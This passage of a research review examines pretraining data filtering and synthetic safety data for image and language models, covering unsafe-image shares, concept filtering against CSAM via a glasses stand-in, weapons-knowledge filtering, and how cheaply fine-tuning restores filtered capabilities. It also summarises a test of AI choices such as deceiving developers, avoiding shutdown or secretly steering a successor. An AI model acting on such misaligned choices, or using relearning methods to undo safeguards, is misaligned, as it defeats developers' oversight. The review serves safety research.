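A likely reason for the difference is that a rare trigger appears only in the poisoned samples, so the model learns no competing response from clean data. But a prompt about a fight resembles many harmless images. If so, the share may be a poor guide for very specific content, such as one person's face.

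### Why "17-fold amplification" misleads

Friedrich and colleagues report that a model trained on 1.2% unsafe data produced 20.6% unsafe output, while one trained on no unsafe images still produced 16.6%. The unsafe images therefore account for only about 4 of the 20.6 points. The paper describes the increase from 1.2% to 20.6% as "a 17-fold amplification", but the same division would give infinity for the model trained on no unsafe images.

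The two percentages also measure different things. One is the unsafe share of the whole training set, and the other is the unsafe share of the images generated from a set of prompts, 90% of which try to elicit unsafe images. On the harmless prompts, 0.9% of the same model's outputs were unsafe, which is lower than the unsafe share of its training data.

All seven models scored about 1% on harmless prompts, and the team concludes that unsafe training data are "invisible to benign users". That conclusion is too strong, because a test with 1,000 images per model could easily miss a doubling from 1% to 2%.

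On adversarial prompts alone, the rate was 18.3% with full filtering, 22.8% with the original data and 28.2% with a 5% unsafe share. Full filtering therefore lowered the rate by 4.5 points from the original data. The team cites a reduction of about 10 points in their discussion, but they are comparing full filtering with the 5% dataset, which they made by copying unsafe images.

### Which kinds of harm respond

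The table shows how often the models generated images in five of LlavaGuard's nine categories, as a percentage of all their output.

| Category | Share of the unsafe training images | Output with 0% unsafe data | With 1.2% | With 9.6% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons or drugs | 37.5 | 2.9 | 3.7 | 3.7 |
| Nudity | 27.9 | 2.7 | 4.5 | 5.1 |
| Violence | 14.3 | 5.0 | 5.5 | 7.1 |
| Sexual content | 13.7 | 2.4 | 3.2 | 3.9 |
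| Self-harm | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 |

Nudity and sexual content account for about 2.6 of the 4 points that the original unsafe images add. Weapons or drugs are the largest category in the training data but add only 0.8 points. This may be because LlavaGuard's policy permits some pictures of weapons, so a model may learn to draw guns even from the filtered data.

The team suggests filtering most strictly for content a model can generate only if it was trained on it, such as nudity, and using other methods for hate and humiliation, which depend more on context. The evidence for rare categories is limited, though. The original data contain only about 200 self-harm images, and the team built the 9.6% dataset by adding an equal number of copies from every category, so each self-harm image was copied roughly 400 times.

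### What remains after full filtering

The 16.6% is four times as large as the effect of the unsafe images, so it needs an explanation. The team trained several more models on data without any images that the filter flagged as unsafe.

| Change to the fully filtered model | Unsafe output rate |
|---|---|
| None | 16.6% |
| Keep only images that all four classifiers call safe | 13.6% |
| Train on 1.5 million real images | 23.1% |
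| Use CLIP as the text encoder | 14.7% |
| Use Safe-CLIP as the text encoder | 9.6% |

LlavaGuard may have missed some unsafe images, since at least two of the other three classifiers flagged 1.0% of the images it passed. The team calls this far too little to explain the remainder, but in their results a 1.2% share of unsafe images adds 4 points, so missed images could plausibly explain the drop from 16.6% to 13.6%. Missed images can't explain the other 13.6% unless all four classifiers fail to detect the same unsafe images.

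The generated training images don't seem to be the cause either. Training on real photographs from MONET, filtered with LlavaGuard in the same way, gave a higher rate. The model may have learned to draw more realistic bodies and wounds from the photographs, but the two datasets also differ in their subjects and captions.

The text encoder, T5-Gemma, may also contribute to the remaining unsafe output, because it was trained on data that the team had not filtered. The first version of the paper attributed all of the remaining unsafe output to it. Replacing it with Safe-CLIP, a version of CLIP trained further to reduce its sensitivity to unsafe content, lowered the rate to 9.6%. The fair comparison is with ordinary CLIP, which gave a rate of 14.7%, so the safety training itself accounts for about 5 points.

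For the revision, the team tried to remove the unsafe part of T5-Gemma's embeddings by subtracting the average difference between 400 unsafe and 400 safe prompts from each prompt's embedding. The unsafe output rate did not fall (15.6% before, 16.8% after), and removing a random direction made no difference either. This rules out only the simplest approach, subtracting a single direction, because an encoder can spread unsafe meaning over many directions. An encoder also has to distinguish a bleeding man from a man in a red shirt for the model to follow prompts well, so some of this ability is hard to remove without making the model less useful.

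The team now favours composition as the explanation, meaning that the image network combines harmless things it has learned, such as a person, a knife and red liquid. This is plausible, but they reached it mainly by elimination. They generated 16 images for each of 256 prompts. None of the images were unsafe for 57% of the prompts, some were for 40%, and all were for 2%. These results fit composition, but also other explanations. Creţu and colleagues test composition more directly by removing one subject from the data while keeping the starting weights and the order of the data the same.

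Some of the remainder is probably false alarms. An earlier version of LlavaGuard wrongly flagged 9.7% of the harmless images in its own test set. At that rate, false alarms on the adversarial prompts could make up about half of the 16.6%.

Results from earlier in training also suggest false alarms. A quarter of the way through, the fully filtered model had an unsafe rate of 33.5%, almost the same as the 33.7% of the model trained on the original data. Its rate then fell to 15.6% on the same prompts. The partly trained model is unlikely to have learned more about violence or nudity than the finished one, so LlavaGuard more likely mistook distorted bodies for injured or naked ones. The team reports no human check of the generated images, though checking a few hundred would give a good estimate of the false alarm rate.

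### The cost in quality

Full filtering had no clear effect on image quality. FID measures how much a set of generated images differs from a set of real ones, and lower is better. The filtered model scored 28.1, and the model trained on the original data scored 27.9. For matching the prompt, the filtered model scored 0.261 and the other model 0.260. A model that predicts human preferences rated the filtered model's images very slightly lower.

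These tests used captions of everyday photographs, so they would not show whether the model got worse at, say, medical illustration or classical sculpture. The filter also removed only 1.2% of the data. The stricter four-classifier filter removed 14.7% of the remaining data, and the team reports no quality scores for the model trained on the resulting dataset.

Broader filters have visibly worsened what models generate. Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion v2.1 and DreamStudio Updates 7-Dec 22* (2022) says that the filter for version 2.0 "dramatically cut down on the number of people in the dataset", which made it harder to generate people. The company loosened the filter for version 2.1 within weeks. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* reports that OpenAI also relaxed its broad filters for sexual and violent images, partly to regain training data, and added narrower ones for graphic sexual and hateful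 images. Filters can also remove harmless subjects that tend to appear alongside the target. One of the filters that Creţu and colleagues used to remove images of children also made the model draw fewer playgrounds.

### After further training

Developers usually fine-tune an image generator before releasing it. Friedrich and colleagues fine-tuned all seven models on about 3,100 attractive images that all four classifiers had classified as safe, and every model became less safe. The fully filtered model's unsafe rate rose from 16.6% to 25.3%.

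The team stresses that the models kept their order and that the gap between the 0% and 9.6% models only shrank from 9.8 points to 6.9. The gap between the 0% and 1.2% models matters more to a developer deciding whether to filter ordinary data, and it shrank from 4 points to 1.3, so most of the benefit of filtering was gone.

The fine-tuning was extreme, since the models saw each image about 1,600 times. When the team fine-tuned the model with Safe-CLIP in the same way, its images broke down into artefacts that triggered the classifier. But a run of 1,000 steps instead of 20,000 raised the T5-Gemma model's rate by the same 8.7 points, so damage from overtraining is probably not the only cause. The team suspects that fine-tuning makes images more realistic, and that realistic images are more often recognisably unsafe. In their tests of 17 open-weight image generators released since October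 2022, newer models also tended to score worse, by about 6 points per year.

### How far the results carry

The main training images came from commercial image generators whose makers may already have filtered their own data and output. The unsafe images in this study are probably milder than those in a raw web crawl, so removing them could have a smaller effect. The models are also small by current standards, although a version three times as large gave similar rates (16.3% and 19.7%).

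"Unsafe" here means any image the classifiers flag, including pictures of weapons and disasters that are legal and often harmless. The results don't cover illegal images, which the team could not lawfully train on or test for.

Friedrich works at Black Forest Labs, which makes FLUX and supplied some of the study's computing power. The company promotes several layers of protection, so it has an interest in the finding that filtering is useful but insufficient. The team has made the models, generated images and labels available to researchers so that they can check the results, but nobody seems to have published an independent replication yet.

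### Earlier comparisons of image generators

OpenAI ran a similar experiment before releasing DALL·E 2. It trained two copies of GLIDE, an earlier image generator, with the same settings, one on filtered data and one on unfiltered data. The filtered model generally produced less explicit or graphic content when prompted for it, but OpenAI gave no figures.

There are figures for Stable Diffusion 2, but the comparison is weaker because Stability AI changed the text encoder as well as filtering the data for sexual content. *Safe Latent Diffusion* (2022) compared versions 1.4 and 2.0 on 4,703 prompts, most of them written by real users. The rate of unsafe outputs fell from 35% to 29% on sexual prompts. Across all kinds of harm it went from 39% to 40%, as expected, since the filter did not cover violence or hate. *Selective Amnesia* (2023) ran a nudity detector on images generated from the same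 set of prompts and counted 295 exposed female breasts for version 1.4 and 154 for version 2.1.

The rate fell most, from 36% to 12%, on prompts such as "Japanese body", which don't ask for nudity. This is a reason to doubt that unsafe training data affect only adversarial prompts. Web pages often pair such ordinary phrases with pornography, while the captions in *No Safe Dose* probably do this much less often.

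Far fewer people used version 2 to make sexual images. *Video Deepfake Abuse* counted 37,075 modified models with a sexual-content tag for version 1 on Civitai, a site for sharing models, and only 186 for version 2. Version 2 was unpopular for everything, though, so the number of tagged models per 100 untagged ones fell much less, from 49 to 20. It rose to 69 for the next major version, SDXL, when the company appears to have gone back to training on sexual images.

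### Vision-language models

There seems to be no equivalent experiment on the pretraining of a vision-language model. The closest is *ToViLaG* (Wang, Yi and colleagues, 2023), which fine-tuned three captioning models and three image generators on 100,000 image-text pairs, of which 1 to 10% were toxic. Toxic output generally increased with the toxic share, though some models were much more sensitive than others. Pairs in which both the image and the text were toxic increased it more than pairs in which only one was. Because the total number of pairs was fixed, the experiment can't separate the effect of the share of toxic pairs from the effect of their number.

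The team also gave toxic images to existing captioning models. BLIP, trained on noisy web data, generated at least one toxic caption in ten attempts for 33% of the images. OFA, trained on smaller and cleaner datasets, did so for 3%. The two models also differ in design, so filtering alone may not explain the gap.

*Understanding and Mitigating Toxicity in Image-Text Pretraining Datasets* (2025) removed toxic image-text pairs from the pretraining data of LLaVA, an open vision-language model, and released the cleaned dataset, but left safety tests for later work.

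## Can a model still produce what was filtered out?

An image generator can draw scenes that none of its training images show. If it has learned giraffes from some pictures and libraries from others, it can put a giraffe in a library. Combining concepts this way makes these models useful, but it also limits filtering, because deleting every picture of a giraffe in a library will not stop the model from drawing that scene.

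### Keeping two subjects apart

Composition matters most for CSAM, which US law defines as any visual depiction of sexually explicit conduct involving a person under 18. Creţu and colleagues point out that this definition joins two concepts, minors and sexually explicit conduct. A model trained on ordinary pictures of children and legal adult pornography learns both, and may combine them even if a filter has removed every illegal image.

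For this reason, the nonprofits Thorn and All Tech Is Human advise developers to keep images of children out of datasets that contain adult sexual content, and several large companies have pledged to follow their recommendations.

Kale, Portnoff and colleagues (2026), in *Preventing AI-Generated CSAM Necessitates New Approaches to AI Safety*, used harmless concepts to test whether a model can generate a combination that was missing from its training data. They trained diffusion models on photographs of people with blonde hair and photographs of people with glasses, but no photograph showed both. The models could still generate blonde people with glasses if there was enough training data.

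A developer can prevent a model from combining children with sexually explicit content by removing either concept from the training data. Removing all people would be safer still, but few users want an image generator that cannot draw people. OpenAI removed people from the training data for one version of GLIDE, and its researchers could not get the model to draw anyone. Creţu and colleagues chose to remove children because "under 18" is easier to define than "sexually explicit". Their definition of children includes drawings, statues and partial views of a body, since a model could learn a child's proportions from a statue.

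In concept filtering, a developer deletes every training pair whose image has a chosen concept, in the hope of making a different, unwanted concept very hard to generate. A concept is any property that an image either has or lacks, such as showing a child.

### What a 94% detection rate leaves behind

The first obstacle is finding the images of children. Creţu and colleagues compared more than 20 detection methods on hand-labelled samples from Conceptual Captions and from LAION-Face, a set of LAION images in which a program had detected faces. Some methods estimated ages from faces or bodies, some used a vision-language model to check whether the image showed a child, and others searched the captions.

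On Conceptual Captions, the best caption method found 59% of the images of children and the best image method found 88%. A vision-language model combined with a long list of caption keywords found 93.9%, the highest rate on either dataset. It also wrongly flagged 35% of the images that showed only adults.

About 7% of the images in Conceptual Captions show children. If the same were true of a web dataset with two billion images, the filter would miss

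2 billion × 0.07 × 0.06 = 8.4 million

images of children. It would also delete a lot of harmless data. The filter removed 27% of Conceptual Captions, which corresponds to about 540 million images here, and roughly three quarters of those would not show a child.

A better detector may be too slow or expensive to run. On LAION-Face, the best method combined two paid services and found 92.4% of the images of children. Labelling all 34 million images with it would have taken an estimated 11,920 days and $23,400, so the team used the method from Conceptual Captions, which found only 87.3% of the images of children in LAION-Face. Filtering with this method left about 519,000 images of children in LAION-Face and 9,800 in Conceptual Captions.

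Kale and colleagues leave open whether removing 99.9% of images of children would be enough. In the two-billion-image example, that would leave 140,000 such images, many more than the 9,800 in Conceptual Captions but a far smaller share of the data. The answer depends on whether the number or the share matters more. Friedrich and colleagues found that the share mattered more for unsafe images in general, but nobody has shown this for a single concept.

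### How many attempts it takes

Generating CSAM is illegal even as a test, so Creţu and colleagues used a harmless stand-in, a child wearing glasses. Glasses replace the sexual content because they, too, change how a person looks. The team trained image generators with the Stable Diffusion 1 architecture on filtered and unfiltered versions of both datasets, reusing an existing text encoder. Human raters then judged whether the generated images showed a child wearing glasses.

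The team measured difficulty by the number of attempts a user needs. If each image has a probability r of showing the target, and the attempts are independent, the probability of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − r)ⁿ

The difficulty is the smallest n for which this probability is at least α, which the team set at 95%. If half of the images succeed (r = 0.5), four attempts give 93.8% and five give 96.9%, so the difficulty is 5. If one in twenty succeeds (r = 0.05), the difficulty is 59.

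| Model | Attempts, Conceptual Captions | Attempts, LAION-Face | Average age, Conceptual Captions | Average age, LAION-Face |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered, prompts written by the team | 12 | 9 | 15.0 | 15.4 |
| Filtered, prompts found by automated search | 9 | 7 | 14.6 | 13.9 |
| Filtered, then fine-tuned | One more than unfiltered | Same as unfiltered | 11.3 | 9.9 |
| Unfiltered | | | 7.6 | 7.4 |

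The ages are the raters' estimates for images they thought showed a child with glasses. Koltermann (2026) reports in *Dataset Filtering Provides Only Limited Protection Against CSAM Generation in Text-to-Image Models*, a summary from the lead researcher's institute, that filtering adds up to about 10 attempts.

A difficulty of 12 means that the filtered model still produced the target in between 22% and 24% of images. Creţu and colleagues suggest that a developer who wants a secure model might aim for one that takes 20 years of attempts to produce the target. If making and checking an image takes three seconds, 20 years allows about 210 million attempts, so no more than about one image in 70 million could succeed. A user with many processors would get through those attempts much sooner.

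In Creţu and colleagues' experiment, some of the children in the remaining images probably wore glasses, so the model may not have relied on composition alone. The experiment with blonde hair rules out leftover examples as an explanation, but it used a simpler task and narrower data. The distinction matters little to a developer as long as detectors miss this many images, because the filtered model can use both the leftover examples and composition.

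The clearest benefit of filtering is that the children in the filtered models' images looked older than those in the unfiltered models' images, by at least six years after adjustment for differences in style and image quality. The number of attempts doesn't account for age, so it understates how much filtering hinders someone seeking images of young children. It also counts images that raters were only slightly confident about, some of which may have looked like young adults. But a depiction of a 15-year-old can still be illegal, and the age difference shrank to about three years after fine-tuning.

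### Public and private weights

Fine-tuning on ordinary pictures of children took few resources and removed most of the protection, returning the number of attempts needed to roughly that of the unfiltered model. Filtering also did not measurably change how well a model could learn to depict one particular child, though only five members of the research team rated those images.

Better detection would not solve this problem. To simulate a perfect filter, Creţu and colleagues took a version of Stable Diffusion released before November 2022 and prompted it to draw Sprigatito, a Pokémon character that first appeared that month. It never produced the character, even when given 20 detailed descriptions five times each. After fine-tuning on pictures of the character, the model drew Sprigatito with glasses in 87 of 100 attempts. The name contains the Spanish word for a small cat, which might have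 helped, but a scrambled name worked almost as well (85 of 100).

Sprigatito is easy to restore because the model could already generate cats and cartoons. The same may be true of a child, who resembles things that a filtered model can generate, such as adults and dolls. The experiment gives some support for filtering the training data of closed models, whose developers keep the weights private, because prompts alone never produced the missing character.

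In closed models, filtering can help even if it only modestly increases the number of attempts a user needs, provided the developer also monitors use. Suppose monitoring detects one in five attempts. The chance of going undetected is then 64% for a user who needs two attempts and 7% for one who needs twelve. The real benefit would be smaller, because repeated attempts resemble one another and a user can spread them over several accounts. Creţu and colleagues tested filtering alone and recommend studying combinations such as filtering with monitoring.

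### What else the filter removes

Filtering out children can change how a model draws subjects that often appear with them. Creţu and colleagues suggest that the LAION-Face model drew fewer playgrounds because that dataset contains only pictures with faces, and most faces in playgrounds belong to children. The same filter did not have this effect on Conceptual Captions, where more than half of the images show no people, so plenty of empty playgrounds remained.

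In both datasets, filtering made the women in pictures of a "mother" look older. In the LAION-Face model, pictures of a "woman" or "mother" also looked more like paintings. A standard measure of image quality showed no significant change in most comparisons, so a developer who relied on it would miss these effects.

The team then tried filters with fewer false alarms. On LAION-Face, these filters fixed the ages of the mothers and the painted look of the women. On Conceptual Captions, they created new problems, including fewer playgrounds. A larger dataset would contain more playgrounds after filtering, but the remaining pictures would still differ from the deleted ones.

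### The limits of testing with a stand-in

It's unclear how well results for glasses predict results for CSAM. Creţu and colleagues acknowledge that the real material is more complex and their images mostly show clothed people with visible faces. A model that easily adds glasses might fail at a harder combination. The team also trained on far less data than commercial developers use. They expect larger filtered datasets to make children easier to generate, because the same detector would miss more images of them.

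Few organisations could test directly whether a model can still produce CSAM. Kale and colleagues explain that reporting hotlines in the United States are allowed to hold CSAM but not to generate it, while most developers are allowed to do neither. Police are allowed to do both but often lack the money or expertise to assess models. As a result, some developers test with stand-ins and others do not test at all. The paper recommends that lawmakers create a secure way for approved institutions to test models directly.

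Several members of that team work at Thorn, which helped write the advice to keep depictions of children separate from adult sexual content. Thorn therefore has reason to defend that advice, but the paper lists both partial cleaning and composition as unsolved problems.

### Filtering weapons knowledge from text

The text-only results for hazardous knowledge look more encouraging. At Anthropic, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) used a classifier to remove documents about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, then trained models from scratch on the remaining data. Their paper, *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, reports that filtering reduced performance on a test of harmful knowledge by 33%.

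This figure is easy to misread. Accuracy on the test fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. The questions have four options, so guessing gives 25%, and the team measured the drop relative to the part above guessing:

(33.7 − 30.8) / (33.7 − 25) = 2.9 / 8.7 ≈ 33%

Subtracting the guessing rate is reasonable, because filtering cannot prevent lucky guesses. But even the unfiltered model had learned few of the answers. Assuming both models guessed at random on the rest, it had learned about 12% and the filtered model about 8%. Each score has a margin of 0.4 points, so the reduction could be between about 25% and 41%. Tests of general knowledge, prose and code showed no significant loss.

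A filter that does well in tests may still fail on real training data. In one of the team's failed attempts, a large model that judged documents against written rules did best on the test documents, which were machine-written. When the team added this model as a second check on real training data, the trained model's harmful knowledge rose slightly instead of falling.

O'Brien and colleagues could measure a larger effect because they trained their unfiltered model until it correctly answered half of the biology questions in the same collection. They found that always choosing the longest answer scored 46%, so they dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. Such shortcuts may also account for some of the 8.7 points in Anthropic's experiment.

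The filtered models have 6.9 billion parameters, and the stricter filter removed 8.4% of the documents used for most of the training. The filtered models withstood 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 305 million tokens of specialist papers. Fine-tuning on unrelated encyclopedia text did not restore the filtered-out knowledge either, but it quickly undid a safeguard added after pretraining.

Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that the computing time for the longest attack O'Brien and colleagues tried costs only about $50. The filtered models were still noticeably worse after that attack, so the estimate doesn't cover full recovery. The data may be the larger obstacle, since the papers came from a project whose dataset and test questions cost more than $200,000 to make. O'Brien and colleagues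 don't expect filtering to withstand unlimited training on good data, but they hope it will hold against people who lack such data.

### Do larger models change the picture?

Filtering has a greater effect on larger models, at least before fine-tuning. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed medical text, a harmless stand-in for harmful content, from the training data of language models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. When they deleted whole medical documents, their largest model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about a thirtieth of the computing power. When they instead hid individual medical words and phrases, the fraction was about one seven-thousandth.

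Maiwald and colleagues removed virus proteins from the training data of protein models. They found that unfiltered models improve quickly on virus proteins as model size increases, while filtered models improve more slowly, so the gap widens. According to the same team, *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) reports the same trend for language models with up to 5 billion parameters.

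The filter is inexpensive to undo even when the gap is wider. Maiwald and colleagues restored the lost performance of their largest model, which has 3 billion parameters, for less than $80 of computing time. Larger models cost more to restore and needed more further training relative to their pretraining. Rathi and Radford found that this ratio falls as model size increases. The results may differ because Maiwald and colleagues pretrained every model on the same amount of data, while Rathi and Radford used more data for larger models.

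In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) found even weaker resistance to relearning. They also removed medical documents, and their filtered language model with 1 billion parameters could predict medical papers as well as an unfiltered model after training on only about 100,000 tokens of them, roughly the length of a novel. They then added one step after every 50 normal training steps, using the removed documents to make the model worse at predicting them. This raised the amount of text needed to 2.1 million tokens, about 20 times as much, with little effect on general performance.

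The gap between 100,000 tokens and 305 million is too large for model size alone to explain. Much of it probably comes from different definitions of recovery. A model can get better at predicting medical papers by learning their vocabulary and style, which takes little text. O'Brien and colleagues' questions require particular facts, many of which the model has to learn separately.

### Why a visual concept may be easier to restore

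Filtering appears to hold up better for weapons knowledge than for images of children, perhaps because weapons knowledge depends more on exact facts. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge, which comes from a small part of the training data, but not for tendencies such as toxicity, which need no exact facts. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* similarly finds filtering more effective for broad fields of knowledge than for narrow behaviours. A visual concept such as "child" needs few exact facts, because a rough likeness is enough and the model can build most of it from adults and other things it already draws.

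Repeated attempts also help more with images than with technical questions. A user can see at once whether a picture shows the intended subject and discard the failures, but someone who lacks the knowledge they're asking for can't easily tell a correct answer from a wrong one.

The supply of training material also differs. Ordinary photographs of children are widely available, whereas good specialist datasets can be expensive. Where specialist data are public, as with proteins, filtered knowledge is also easy to recover.

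These are plausible reasons, but no experiment has compared the two cases fairly. The image study counted the attempts needed to get one success, while the text studies measured average accuracy or prediction error. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists filtering across different kinds of data as an unsolved problem. It also says that larger models, which learn more from each example, may need more thorough filtering.

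### Knowledge that arrives in a picture

To test how well models trained on filtered data use information supplied in the prompt, O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers. Filtered and unfiltered models both did well when a question came with its summary. Adding a safeguard that disrupts how the model processes hazardous text largely prevented models from doing well even with the summary, but no defence they tried withstood fine-tuning combined with supplied text.

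Vision-language models can read text in images, so a photograph of the same summary would probably work just as well, and a labelled diagram might too. There seems to be no published test of this, and O'Brien and colleagues studied only text models. The added risk is small if the user already understands the page, because they learn nothing new from the model. The risk is greater if the user has a diagram but cannot interpret it, since the model may be able to explain it using general science that no filter would remove.

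Diagrams can also bring knowledge that was filtered out back into the training data. A keyword filter that checks only captions will pass a technical drawing captioned "Figure 3". If a captioner transcribes the words in the drawing, the recaptioned pair contains the text the filter was meant to exclude. Developers who want to remove such knowledge from image-text data therefore need to check the text inside images and run the filter again after recaptioning.

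When an image generator's training data lacks a concept, a user can supply it in a picture. Creţu and colleagues tested models that take only text, but many newer generators also edit photographs. Kale and colleagues report that offenders already misuse editing tools on ordinary photographs of children. Removing children from the training data may do little to prevent this, because the photograph already shows a child. Removing adult sexual content would target what the photograph doesn't provide.

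## Can synthetic data make a model safer?

Deleting harmful material also removes useful knowledge, and the model can still combine what remains into something harmful. Instead of deleting the material, a developer can have a language model rewrite it or a classifier label it. A developer can also leave the web data unchanged and add synthetic examples of good conduct.

The controlled evidence that synthetic pretraining data can make a model safer comes from four teams that pretrained text-only language models to test this. Nearly all the multimodal studies instead adjust a finished model, which costs far less but doesn't change its pretraining.

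### Safety Pretraining, step by step

In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) trained text-only models with 1.7 billion parameters. They first had an OpenAI model score 10,000 web documents from 0 (safe) to 5 (very harmful), then used these scores to train a small classifier on text embeddings. A larger language model also scored each document by following written instructions. The team kept the higher of the two scores, which favours recall over precision.

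The invented example below shows what can then happen to a harmful post.

| Treatment | Text |
|---|---|
| Original | Vans leave parcels all over Elm Road at noon and nobody's home till five. Free stuff, just walk up and take it. |
| Rephrased | Some thieves look for streets where parcels sit outside all afternoon. It can seem like a crime without a victim, but one of those boxes may hold somebody's medicine. |
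| Refusal | Daniel asks a librarian which streets are empty when the parcels arrive. The librarian won't help with theft, explains why, and suggests a shop that sells second-hand goods. |
| Moral education | An article on a school website explains what parcel theft costs the neighbours and why it is wrong. |
| Tagged | The original post, with a warning marker inserted at random points |

A document normally gets only some of these treatments, depending on its score. If the score is 1 to 3, a language model rephrases the text in one of twelve styles, such as a podcast or a classroom lecture. For example, a web page about a postcard of a 1920 lynching in Minnesota became a conversation in which a parent explains the picture to a child. Rephrasing produced about 100 billion tokens.

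Documents with scores of 4 and 5 became dialogues in which one speaker makes a harmful request and the other politely refuses. The team replaced the labels "User" and "Assistant" with various names and occupations to diversify the dialogues. A language model then turned the dialogues into articles, which make up the moral education data.

The tag is a special marker placed only in harmful passages, at random positions amounting to 5% of their length. When the trained model generates text, a modified search looks one token ahead and drops the half of the candidate continuations most likely to lead to the tag.

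To test the results, the team gave every model ordinary safety training, and all of them then refused nearly all harmful requests. The team next fine-tuned the models on school maths problems, which tends to weaken safety training even though the problems are unrelated to safety. The table shows each model's attack success rate after this fine-tuning, which is the share of harmful requests it fulfils.

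| Pretraining data | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Raw web data | 38.8% |
| Only documents with a score of 0 | 43.8% |
| The same, plus rephrased documents | 33.6% |
| The same, plus refusals | 25.1% |
| The same, plus moral education | 20.0% |
| The same, plus tags | About 8% |

Training only on the safest documents made the model less safe than training on everything. The difference was only 5 points, whereas the synthetic data lowered the rate by almost 24. Maini and colleagues think the model became less safe because a model that has never seen harmful text can't learn how to respond to it. But they also say that training only on safe documents risks losing a lot of factual coverage. That could also explain the result, and the experiment doesn't separate the two explanations.

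The tags seem to work only if the model is pretrained on them. A model with standard pretraining and tags only in fine-tuning stayed at about 30%. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Safe Data*, add that the tags are much less effective without the modified search, which anyone who downloads the model can leave out. They developed a competing method, but they also tested the released model, SafeLM, directly. After they fine-tuned it on harmful answers, its attack success rate rose above 75%, and it stayed above 60% even with the modified search.

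General performance did not drop on standard tests. The evidence on needless refusals is less clear. The paper's introduction mentions a modest loss of helpfulness, but its test on 300 harmless requests found none. Maini is also affiliated with the data-curation company DatologyAI.

### Stories about well-behaved AI

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) asked whether language models behave worse because their training data contains so much text about AI systems that misbehave. They trained text-only models with 6.9 billion parameters on about 550 billion tokens, varying only what the data contained about AI.

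Their test has 4,174 questions written by Claude Opus 4.5. Each question describes a situation and offers two actions, one of them misaligned, such as deceiving the developers or avoiding shutdown. In one question, an AI is designing its successor and can make it either follow the developers' goals or secretly serve the AI's own.

For 2,671 of the questions, other language models wrote research papers, news articles, film plots and similar documents about AIs in comparable situations. About 7.5 million documents describe an AI that acts well, and about as many describe one that acts badly. Either set made up roughly 1% of a model's training data. The remaining questions had no matching documents, so they test whether the effect carries over.

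| Pretraining data | Misaligned choices, questions with matching documents | Misaligned choices, other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Stories of misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Stories of well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples, in the form of stories, worked much better than removing bad ones, and it didn't require discarding the 9% of documents that the filter had flagged. Doing both worked about as well as adding the stories alone. Most of the advantage remained after identical post-training. With an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on good examples then chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the unfiltered model. Average performance on general tests fell by at most 4 points.

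A model that picked at random would score 50% on these questions, so the unfiltered model's 45% may reflect a lack of preference more than a learned preference for deception. The questions without matching documents came from different sources than the rest, but the same model wrote both sets in the same format, so a model being tested could do well on them partly by learning what a well-behaved answer sounds like. The test also measures which action a model selects, and the model might act differently when working on its own over a long task.

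### Labels and reflections inside the text

In Li and colleagues' method, Safety Reflection Pretraining, a small classifier labels every passage of up to about 100 words. The label follows the passage and is either "Safe" or "Unsafe" with the kind of harm. The text ends after an "Unsafe" label, so that the model learns to stop. The model practises judging text throughout pretraining and keeps judging its own answers when people use it.

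To compare this with filtering and rewriting, the team built an artificial world of drugs and their effects and trained a very small language model on it. Telling someone that a drug causes heart failure counts as harmless, because patients need to know about side effects, but naming such a drug to someone who wants to cause heart failure counts as harmful. The table gives attack success rates when the attacker supplies the start of the answer and after fine-tuning on harmless data.

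| Treatment of the pretraining data | Attacker starts the answer | After harmless fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the harmful statements | 30.6% | 43.2% |
| Rewrite them as warnings | 43.0% | 62.0% |
| Remove every mention of a harmful effect | Near 0% | Near 0% |
| Remove the harmful statements and label the rest | 7.6% | 2.2% |

Filtering failed because the model could reverse the remaining facts. If it knows that drug B leads to heart failure, it can work out an answer to the harmful question. Similarly, an image generator can combine two harmless subjects into a harmful image. Removing every mention of a harmful effect prevented these inferences, but accuracy on safe questions fell from 73% to 54%.

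Rewriting helped in Maini and colleagues' experiment but did worse than removal here, probably because a warning about a drug still describes what the drug does. Maini and colleagues measured whether a model keeps refusing, and a model can learn to refuse from a rewritten document that still contains the facts.

Li and colleagues trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on real web text. The model with labels in both pretraining and post-training recognised 91% of unsafe answers, compared with 80% for one with labels only in post-training, but its precision was lower, at 95% rather than 98%. The labels also protected it against several attacks, including fine-tuning, as long as the developer controlled the process, mixed a few of the original safety examples into the user's data and prompted the model to start each answer with a label. Without these measures, the attack success rate after fine-tuning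 on harmful data rose from 7% to 79.5%. The method therefore offers little protection to models with public weights.

In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) replaced one-word labels with short comments. They wrote a constitution, a list of values for the finished assistant. A language model then read documents up to a random point and added a first-person comment, averaging 53 tokens, on how the text relates to those values. The team did this for every document it judged harmful (5.5% of the training text) and for an equal amount of harmless text, so that the assistant's voice would not appear only next to harmful text.

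The experiments used text-only models with up to 3 billion parameters. The models trained with comments resisted attacks better than either a standard model or one that had not learned to predict the harmful documents. The benefits shrank when the post-training examples did not match the voice in the comments.

The two studies that tested timing reached different conclusions about how early a developer needs to start. Tice and colleagues got most of the benefit by adding their stories only in the last 10% of training. Minder and colleagues found that adding comments at the end was enough to make the model resist attacks, but did not change which values it put first or how often it chose the risky action in a dilemma. Starting at the beginning gave an advantage of about 4 points on those dilemmas in their small model and 19 in the larger one. The studies used different tests and kinds of text,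 so the results may differ more because of what each team added than because of when they added it.

### Safe-CLIP changes a finished model

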